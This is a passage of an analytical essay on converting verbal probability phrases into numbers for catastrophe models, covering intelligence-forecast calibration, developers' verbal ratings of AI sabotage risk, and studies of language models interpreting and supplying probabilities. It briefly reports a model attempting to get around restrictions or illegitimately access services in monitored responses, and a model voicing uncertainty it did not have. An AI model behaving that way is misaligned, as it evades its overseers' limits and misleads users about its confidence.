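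The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of the 1,514 forecasts. Their Brier score was 0.074, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by always giving the events' overall frequency as the probability. Including the vaguely worded forecasts, each at a probability of 50%, worsened the score only to 0.097. Barnes was assessing his own former unit, but the two experts who judged the outcomes didn't belong to it.

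The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than their numbers implied, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The typical gap between the numbers and the actual frequencies was about 13 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes found that they could shrink it by making every forecast f more extreme:

corrected forecast = f^2.2 / (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

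This formula turns 0.75 into about 0.92, and 0.1 into about 0.008. A modeller who entered 10% when these analysts said "very unlikely" might therefore have been more than ten times too high. But the researchers tested the formula on the same forecasts they used to fit it, and they warn other organisations not to copy it without studying their own records. They also tried a simpler version that uses only the nine permitted values, in which 1 out of 10 becomes 0. That is fine for improving an average score but dangerous in a Bayesian network, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

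*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later paper by the same researchers, examined 3,622 forecasts. They could code 2,013 of these by translating phrases such as "likely" into numbers, and the coded forecasts were again very well calibrated but underconfident. This result doesn't cover the other 44%, which they could not code.

A modeller can also use a record like this to translate words, by counting how often events described as "very unlikely" happen. If 1% of them do, the modeller could enter 1% without asking anyone what the phrase means. This is a sensible way to use future forecasts from the same source, but it doesn't separate what the analysts meant from how well calibrated they were. They may have meant 1% and been right, or meant 10% and been underconfident. The Canadian numbers suggest they were underconfident, although an analyst who meant 3% had no option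 between 0 and 10%.

### Good scores and missed disasters

Tetlock and Mellers, who led the Good Judgment Project and were among Friedman's co-authors, doubted in *Judging political judgment* (2014) how far the Canadian result would generalise. They noted that 96% of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead, and that more than half earned a nearly perfect score of 0 or 0.01. The questions may have been easy, and experts rated their difficulty only afterwards, when they already knew the answers. In Tetlock's earlier research, political experts did much worse, but many of their forecasts were for five or more years ahead, and the experts were not accountable for them.

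Tetlock and Mellers also point out that the Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, even though analysts whose only error was to miss World War III shouldn't expect much praise. If the Canadian analysts had also given a probability of 0 to a world war that then happened, their average score would have worsened by less than 0.001, from 0.074 to about 0.075.

A correct forecast can be misleading. Suppose an analyst says that a fatal clash between Chinese and Japanese forces is very unlikely this year, and none occurs. The forecast gets an excellent score even if the two sides came within seconds of shooting. Someone who gave a higher probability may have understood the situation better.

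### "Very low" and "low" in AI risk ratings

AI developers now publish verbal ratings of catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that the company's Claude models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. They called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use in summer 2025. Anthropic later rated Claude Opus 4.6 in almost the same words.

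Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, also rates the risk as "very low", "but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", a more capable model assessed in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the risk as very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Anthropic kept the same phrase even though it thought the risk had risen, so a modeller who entered the same number for every "very low" would miss the increase.

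The card for Opus 5 gives no number for "very low" where it states the rating, and no criterion separating it from "low". Anthropic had already rated the risk from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low. It gave Opus 5 the same rating because it judged the new model to be no more capable overall and its alignment no more worrying. This is a reasonable way to rank models, but a chain of comparisons can't produce a probability if the first model in the chain didn't have one.

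Anthropic is much more exact about capabilities. It sets cut-offs that people can check a model against, even if they dispute where the cut-offs lie. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. To decide whether Opus 5 had sped up progress that much, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of the pace. On two virology tests, it treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872.

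The event is also hard to define precisely. Anthropic's rating concerns "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable, and the sentence gives no time limit. The underlying threat model is about actions that raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. In a Bayesian network, such an action would be a parent of the catastrophe, so a modeller would still need the probability of catastrophe given the action.

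Using the range for the nearest phrase on an official scale could overstate the probability Anthropic meant. The American range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%, with a midpoint of 12.5%, and nothing suggests that Anthropic meant anything so high. It could have meant one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

The two ratings are close enough that Anthropic itself mixed them up. Its system card for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) originally called the alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic corrected the summary in June. This was probably a slip, but the summary gave no number that readers could have used to spot it.

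### When the rating changed

In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in a Risk Report (publication covered in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). It kept the new rating in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosure of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

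The change counts in favour of the ratings, since it shows that they can change in response to new evidence. But it isn't obvious whether Anthropic raised its estimate of the probability or kept the same central estimate and became less sure of it.

Greater uncertainty about a risk can justify raising its probability. Suppose you were sure that a risk was 0.1%, and then an incident convinces you there is a 10% chance that it is 5%. Your overall probability becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, almost six times as high, although you still think 0.1% is the most likely value. Readers could see this if a developer published both figures, but not if it only called the risk "low".

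The ratings also seem to treat uncertainty inconsistently. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models. If that reading is right, growing doubt led Anthropic to change its rating for another risk but not for this one.

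A developer who worries that a single figure would look like a measurement could publish a wide range such as 0.01–1%, which would still rule out 12.5%. The written arguments behind the ratings are useful even without numbers. Reviewers such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models and independently reviewed the pilot report, can find a gap in an argument without knowing what "very low" means, but they can't check whether the rating is well calibrated.

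### How long a record would have to be

Records work well for events that happen often. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, and that they were overconfident by only about 3%. Some AI misbehaviour also happens often enough to be counted. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. A company can measure a rate that low because its models produce so many responses, provided its monitoring catches the attempts.

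Catastrophes don't provide such a record. Suppose a developer has released ten models with a "very low" rating and none has led to a catastrophe. If every model carried the same independent risk, this record would rule out only a risk above about 26% per model, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above 1% would take 299 models without a catastrophe, and above 0.1% would take about 3,000.

The assumption of equal risk is also wrong, and it understates the risk from the next model. Newer models are more capable, and Anthropic thinks the risk has risen, so a safe record with older models is weaker evidence about the next one. An action that raises the odds of a later catastrophe might also go unnoticed for years, so nobody could be sure that the ten apparent successes were real.

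A developer could build a more useful record by forecasting less serious events. Before each release, it could give a probability that users will find a way around a particular safeguard within three months, or that monitoring will detect a specified kind of misbehaviour, and publish the Brier scores afterwards. If it gave its verbal ratings alongside the numbers, readers would learn how often events it calls "very low" risks happen.

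Applying that frequency to a catastrophe would still require two assumptions that can't be tested with the record. The first is that the developer uses the phrase in the same way for catastrophes as for the events in the record, although the experiments on context suggest that people often don't. The second is that it judges unprecedented events as well as familiar ones. If "very low" risks of a safeguard failing came true 2% of the time, that would be good evidence about safeguards but not a sound basis for entering 2% as the probability that civilisation ends.

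## Tests of language models as translators and respondents

A language model can do three jobs for someone building a catastrophe model. It can convert an author's phrase, such as "very likely", into a number, use such phrases to indicate how reliable its own answers are, and supply a probability that the text doesn't contain. Each job needs its own test, because a language model that does well on one can do badly on another. Researchers can test the first by comparing the language model's numbers with the ones people give for the same phrases, the second by counting how often the answers it calls "likely" turn out to be right, and the third by comparing the probabilities it supplies with published ones.

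### Reading a phrase as a number

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models from six companies to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The prompt gave each expression without a surrounding sentence, and the models answered ten times. A second version of the prompt also asked for a reason in three or four sentences. The researchers compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people.

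The models' averages were close to people's for most of the expressions. The clearest exception was "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people. Estimates also varied most between models for this expression. Petridis and colleagues report that the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but an average of 51 puts "possible" level with "even chance", and people place "even chance" well above "possible".

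The models gave almost exactly 0, 50 and 100 for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The prompt made this easier by explaining that 0 means an event definitely won't happen, 50 is a coin flip and 100 means it definitely will. The researchers added this explanation because some models read the scale in reverse in early trials.

They also checked whether opposites add up to 100:

gap = average for a word + average for its opposite − 100

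| Pair | Gap for models | Gap for people |
|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | −0.1 | −2 |
| very unlikely / very likely | −4.3 | −7 |
| improbable / probable | −8.8 | −16 |
| unlikely / likely | −4.3 | −15 |

The models' numbers for opposite phrases, such as "unlikely" and "likely", come closer to adding up to 100% than people's do, but the size of the difference depends on which people the models are compared with. In Kucharski's quiz, the gap for that pair was only −8.4 points, so using the quiz as the benchmark reduces the difference between models and people from about 11 points to 4.

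The models gave higher numbers than people for both positive and negative words. Their averages for "likely", "unlikely", "probable" and "improbable" were about 4.5 points higher overall than those in Mosteller and Youtz, calculated from the last two rows of the table.

In their summary, Petridis and colleagues emphasise the upward shift for negative words. The evidence that this shift is larger than the one for positive words is weak, and the researchers themselves call it suggestive. The difference averaged 2.1 points across the 19 models, with a median of 0.9, and was of borderline significance (p = .05 on one test and .067 on another). It was not significant when the models had to give reasons.

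The overall shift matters more than this difference for a catastrophe model. If people would put each of three steps in a chain at 20%, adding 4.5 points to each would make the product about 1.8 times as high.

Asking models for reasons usually made each one more consistent but moved their answers further apart. It also caused some strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes put "impossible" near 0 and sometimes at 50, and once reversed the scale and answered 90. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, put "almost certain" at 1 because it was estimating how likely anyone was to type the text of the prompt. Saving only the numbers would hide the causes of these mistakes.

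Several larger models became less consistent about "possible" when they gave reasons, although they were steady on nearly everything else. They may have been switching between the word's two meanings. Ten answers per model were too few to test whether the answers formed two groups, as people's do.

### Other languages and the model's own opinion

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal are less favourable about models. Their paper, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compares how models and people interpret 17 probability phrases. The USC Information Sciences Institute announced its publication in *npj Complexity*. One of the three wrote in Fortune (2026) that models "often fail to align with humans when communicating uncertainty".

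In one study, GPT-4 could consistently match probability phrases to statistical information, but a significant performance gap remained. Language models' interpretations of the phrases also diverged from people's when the prompts used Chinese or assigned gendered roles. A test in English may therefore be an unreliable guide for a modeller who uses the same language model on a Chinese report.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a model can put phrases in roughly the right order and still be 14 points too high for one of them. Tang and colleagues' work was also circulating by 2024, so it mostly concerns older models than those Petridis and colleagues tested.

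In real use, a phrase such as "unlikely" describes a particular claim, and the model may have learned a good deal about that claim. Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether this knowledge affects how the model interprets the phrase. They first gave 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked for the probability from Sonia's point of view. The people couldn't know whether the statements were true, so they had little basis for opinions of their own.

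The researchers then gave people and ten models similar sentences about general knowledge, half of them true and half false. For example, if a speaker thinks it "likely" that Lima is the capital of Peru, "likely" should be read the same way whether or not the speaker is right about the capital. The researchers scored each answer by the share of people in the first study who chose the same number for the phrase.

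Seven of the ten models gave the phrases numbers similar to those people gave. But the models tended to give a phrase a higher number when the statement was true than when it was false, and they did so far more than people did.

Belém and colleagues also show that a model can change how confident a claim sounds when it summarises a text. In June 2024 they asked ChatGPT for headlines about two imaginary studies. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activity was the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that they "conclude" this. In the other, scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination made autism more likely, and ChatGPT wrote only of a "possible link". The second headline understates the imaginary scientists' confidence, though a reader may welcome it because vaccines don't cause autism.

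These models are now old, and Petridis and colleagues can't show whether newer ones still do this, because they tested words without statements. A modeller can check directly. If an author writes that people are "unlikely" to regain control of an AI system, the modeller can ask the language model what probability "unlikely" expresses there, and then what it expresses in a sentence saying that Maria's boss is "unlikely" to have two pets. A large difference between the two numbers would show that the topic is affecting the model's reading. Some difference is reasonable, because people also interpret these words differently depending on the event, but the modeller should know how large it is before treating the model's number as the author's probability.

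### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent when turning numbers into words and back. They gave the model a number, such as 83, and asked for the word or short phrase that best described it. If the model answered "very likely", they asked in a separate query what probability "very likely" stands for. An answer of 90 would be an error of 7 points. They did this five times for each of 30 randomly chosen numbers and averaged the 150 errors.

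An average error means little without a baseline. A model that ignored the question and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. That is a better baseline than 33.3, the average difference between two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 100, which is too easy to beat.

A perfectly consistent model would still make some errors if it had only a few numbers to choose from. Suppose it uses k numbers, each at the midpoint of a range 100/k wide. The distance from the midpoint varies from zero to half the width of the range, so it averages a quarter of the width:

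lowest possible average error = (100/k) / 4 = 25/k

The researchers counted how many different numbers each model returned and used this as k. Some of their results were:

| Model | Numbers used (k) | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
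| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral 7B and two other small models did worse than always answering 50. To test whether each model did better than chance, the researchers randomly re-paired its starting numbers with its final answers 5,000 times. Mistral 7B's real pairs were not significantly better than the shuffled ones. The result for Llama 3 8B depended on how strictly they corrected for testing 19 models. The other 17 did better than chance.

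Some errors came from the models' choice of word. GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same word for the same number, while Gemma4 8B used about three different words in five attempts at the same number.

A model's size seems to affect its accuracy more than its age does. The average error was 4.6 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1. Using the cheapest model could be a bad mistake, even for someone with thousands of phrases to translate.

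The test measures only whether a model uses and interprets probability words consistently. A model that used "likely" for 20% and also read "likely" as 20% would get a perfect score, although hardly any human reader would understand the word that way.

The models had to answer in whole numbers, both here and in the main test. Belém and colleagues used steps of five. A model could not answer 0.1% for "extremely unlikely", so neither study can show how well models interpret phrases for very rare events.

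### How often the model's own "likely" is right

One way to judge how far to trust a language model's answer is to look at the words it uses. Duan and colleagues asked models questions about mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge, and told them to include expressions such as "almost certain" or "likely" in their answers. They then gave each expression its value from their table of how people interpreted 115 phrases.

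The test measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 0.5 means that the words don't help to tell right answers from wrong ones. The human values exceeded 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, at 0.41, which means its wording was somewhat more confident when it was wrong.

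Duan and colleagues then developed VOCAL, a method that ignores what people mean by a phrase and finds the value that best predicts whether the model is right:

1. Collect answers to questions with known answers, and note the phrases in each one.
2. Give every phrase an adjustable value between 0 and 1, and let c be the average value of the phrases in an answer.
3. Let z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
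4. Adjust the values to make the average of −z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c) as small as possible.

If a phrase always appears alone, its best value is the fraction of answers using it that are correct. If 30 of 40 answers using "likely" are correct, the best value for "likely" is 0.75.

Some phrases are too rare to estimate this way, so VOCAL also adds a small penalty for giving similar phrases very different values. It measures similarity by shared three-part sequences, apparently of letters. "Likely" and "unlikely" are very similar by that measure, so the penalty would push their values closer together even though they have opposite meanings.

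VOCAL raised GPT-4o's result on the mathematics problems from 0.41 to about 0.6. On a harder set, it reached 0.715 for the model DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 0.520 and 0.567 for two standard methods that use the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. Values learned from one model's science answers also worked fairly well for other models, with results between 0.60 and 0.72. The fitted values themselves look very odd, though. These are some for GPT-4o on science questions:

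| Phrase | Value from people | Value from VOCAL |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The table doesn't establish Duan and colleagues' conclusion that models and people attach different levels of uncertainty to the same words. GPT-4o had an average error of only about 7 points in the number-to-word test, so it can't usually have been treating "likely" as 0%.

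The difference arises because VOCAL measures how often answers given with a phrase are correct, while a reading test measures what probability the model takes the phrase to mean. Suppose a model understands "likely" as 70% and uses it for 100 answers. If the questions are hard, 40 of the answers might be correct, and if they are easy, 95 might be. VOCAL would assign "likely" 0.40 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, although the model understood the word the same way in both. The Canadian intelligence analysts showed a similar mismatch, since events they put at 10% happened less often than that.

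The model may also express uncertainty that it doesn't have. When Duan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.1 how to make yourself sneeze, it gave the right answer in all five ordinary attempts. When asked to express uncertainty, it gave the same answer but added that it was "not completely confident".

Many of the fitted values are probably noise. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, "not completely confident" came out at 0.003 on medical questions and 0.760 on science questions. On the medical questions, "highly probable" got 1.000 and "highly likely" got 0.008. For GPT-4o, eight expressions, including "because", shared the value 0.355. VOCAL may still be useful for ranking a model's answers, but these values are not suitable as a dictionary for turning words into probabilities.

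In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's wording matches how much its answers vary. They asked each question many times. A model that names the same film director in nine attempts out of ten should sound more confident than one that names a different director each time. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the variation.

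Three small models scored between 0.52 and 0.59, even when prompted to express uncertainty. The researchers then trained the models on their own answers, with uncertainty phrases added to match how often each answer came up. The better of two training methods raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points for the model they checked. The phrases still don't show whether an answer is correct, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will learn to label it "certain".

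To turn a human author's "likely" into a number, a modeller needs the probability that a language model assigns to the word, not how often the model's own "likely" answers are correct. That success rate helps the modeller judge how far to trust the model's own claims, provided it comes from similar questions.

### Filling probability tables

Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, tested whether language models can supply probabilities themselves. They took 80 published Bayesian networks, in fields from medicine to finance, and removed the numbers from their probability tables. They gave the models each network's diagram and a description of each node, then asked for the missing probabilities row by row.

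The researchers either asked the model for the probabilities of every state in one row at once, or asked about each state separately and scaled the answers to add up to 1. Separate questions worked better for seven of the eight models.

To measure the error in a row, Nafar and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same distance D that the conditional trees study used for the value of information. They weighted each row by how often its conditions occur in the original network:

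network error = sum over all rows of P(parents are in that row's states) × D(original row, model's row)

Without any data, the strongest simple baseline was to give every state in a row the same probability. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 beat it on at least one way of asking. The difference was clearly significant for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 and o3-mini when they answered separate questions. Performance fell sharply when the researchers hid what the nodes meant or swapped their names, so the models were using the content of the questions.

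Taking estimates directly from the model's next-word probabilities was worse than choosing numbers at random. The probability that a model completes an answer with "true" rather than "false" is evidently a poor estimate of how often the event happens.

Models designed to reason at length did no better than the others, and two of them, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than comparable models not designed to do so. Telling models to answer without an explanation made no overall difference.

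For rare events, an answer can easily beat equal probabilities and still be far from correct. Suppose the original table gives an event a probability of 0.01. With base-2 logarithms, which Nafar and colleagues used, an answer of 0.5 has an error of 0.919. An answer of 0.05 is five times too high, but its error is only 0.036, about 96% smaller.

The weighting makes this worse for catastrophe models. If a row applies only when two safeguards have failed, and that happens 1% of the time, its error counts for only a hundredth as much as if the row always applied. This is sensible for judging a network's everyday predictions, but it gives almost no weight to the rows that matter most in a disaster. Nafar and colleagues also calculated a version that weights every row equally and found the same overall trends.

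One of the networks with four or five states per node predicts dust explosions in industrial plants, and the models did not consistently beat the baselines on it. A single network is too little evidence that models are bad at estimating probabilities for disasters in general, but this one is closer to a catastrophe model than most of the others.

It is also unclear how often an "error" means that the model was wrong. The collection these networks come from includes tables that experts filled in and tables that were generated artificially, so a model may only have disagreed with somebody's judgment. On the other hand, the networks are public, so the models may have seen some of the answers during training.

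### Combining a model's guess with data

Nafar and colleagues' more promising result comes from treating the model's answer as a starting point and correcting it with real cases. If q is the model's probability and the event happened in c out of n cases, the new estimate is:

p = (α × q + c) / (α + n)

The weight α is the number of imaginary cases the model's answer counts as. If the model's answer is 0.2, α is 10, and the event happened in 3 out of 30 real cases, the estimate is (2 + 3)/40 = 0.125.

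Starting from GPT-4o's answers worked better than starting from equal probabilities at every sample size tested, and it helped most with between 3 and 30 samples. Three samples combined with GPT-4o's answers gave a better network than 30 samples alone. With 10,000 samples, the data alone did best.

The method helps only when there are at least a few cases. For an AI catastrophe, c and n are both zero, so the formula returns q, the model's original guess. The method could still help with earlier steps in the chain, such as how often users get past a safeguard, where a company could collect a small sample.

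### Testing forecasts for coherence

Researchers can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other before the outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues automated this check with a system that generates logically related questions, asks a model for a forecast on each, and calculates how much money someone could make by betting against the answers.

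For example, suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. Somebody could sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

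This suggests that incoherence could also be a useful warning sign for questions about the distant future, although the relationship comes from questions with known answers.

Nafar and colleagues' separate questions would also have made a good coherence test, but scaling the answers to total 1 removes the evidence. If a model gives catastrophe a probability of 0.03 and no catastrophe 0.72, the total is 0.75. Scaling changes these to 0.04 and 0.96, which raises the risk by a third and hides the contradiction between the original answers. A modeller should save those answers and check their totals before scaling.

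Language models are easier to test this way than people, who remember what they said. The modeller can ask a language model about the steps and the whole chain in separate conversations, so it can't multiply its earlier answers.

### When one model reads the text and answers the questions

AMTAIR uses language models both to read an argument and to fill in what its author left out. If a model's own opinion affects its reading, that opinion enters the network twice.

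Suppose an author calls the first of three steps "unlikely", meaning 0.2, and gives no probability for the other two, but would also have said 0.2 for those if asked. The author's overall risk is then 0.008. A language model's own estimate is 0.6 for every step. It converts "unlikely" to 0.28, a fifth of the way from the author's 0.2 to its own 0.6, and enters 0.6 for the other two steps. The product is about 0.10, nearly 13 times the author's figure. The biased conversion of "unlikely" multiplies the result by 1.4, and filling in the two missing probabilities multiplies it by 9.

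The two jobs should therefore be separate. One model can find the author's probability phrases and leave a blank where the author gives none. A different model, or preferably experts, can then fill the blanks without seeing the author's other estimates.

A modeller can also test whether the first request works by taking an argument with explicit probabilities, such as Carlsmith's, changing one from 0.40 to 0.15 and deleting another. A reliable language model should return 0.15 for the first and a blank for the second. If it returns the original numbers, it is probably relying on what it learned about Carlsmith's report in training.

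Running the same model again can't replace this test. A model can make the same unsupported guess every time, so close agreement between runs doesn't show that the text settles the question. Nafar and colleagues repeated some questions up to five times at a low temperature and found that the repetition made no meaningful difference to the overall results.

Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies. These include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3, which supplied much of the evidence on probability tables, and the models that Duan and colleagues and Belém and colleagues tested. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, among the most recent models that Petridis and colleagues tested, have successors. Newer models may interpret phrases better and give better probabilities, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1, so a modeller who switches to a new model should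 repeat the tests on the phrases and kinds of event that the network contains.
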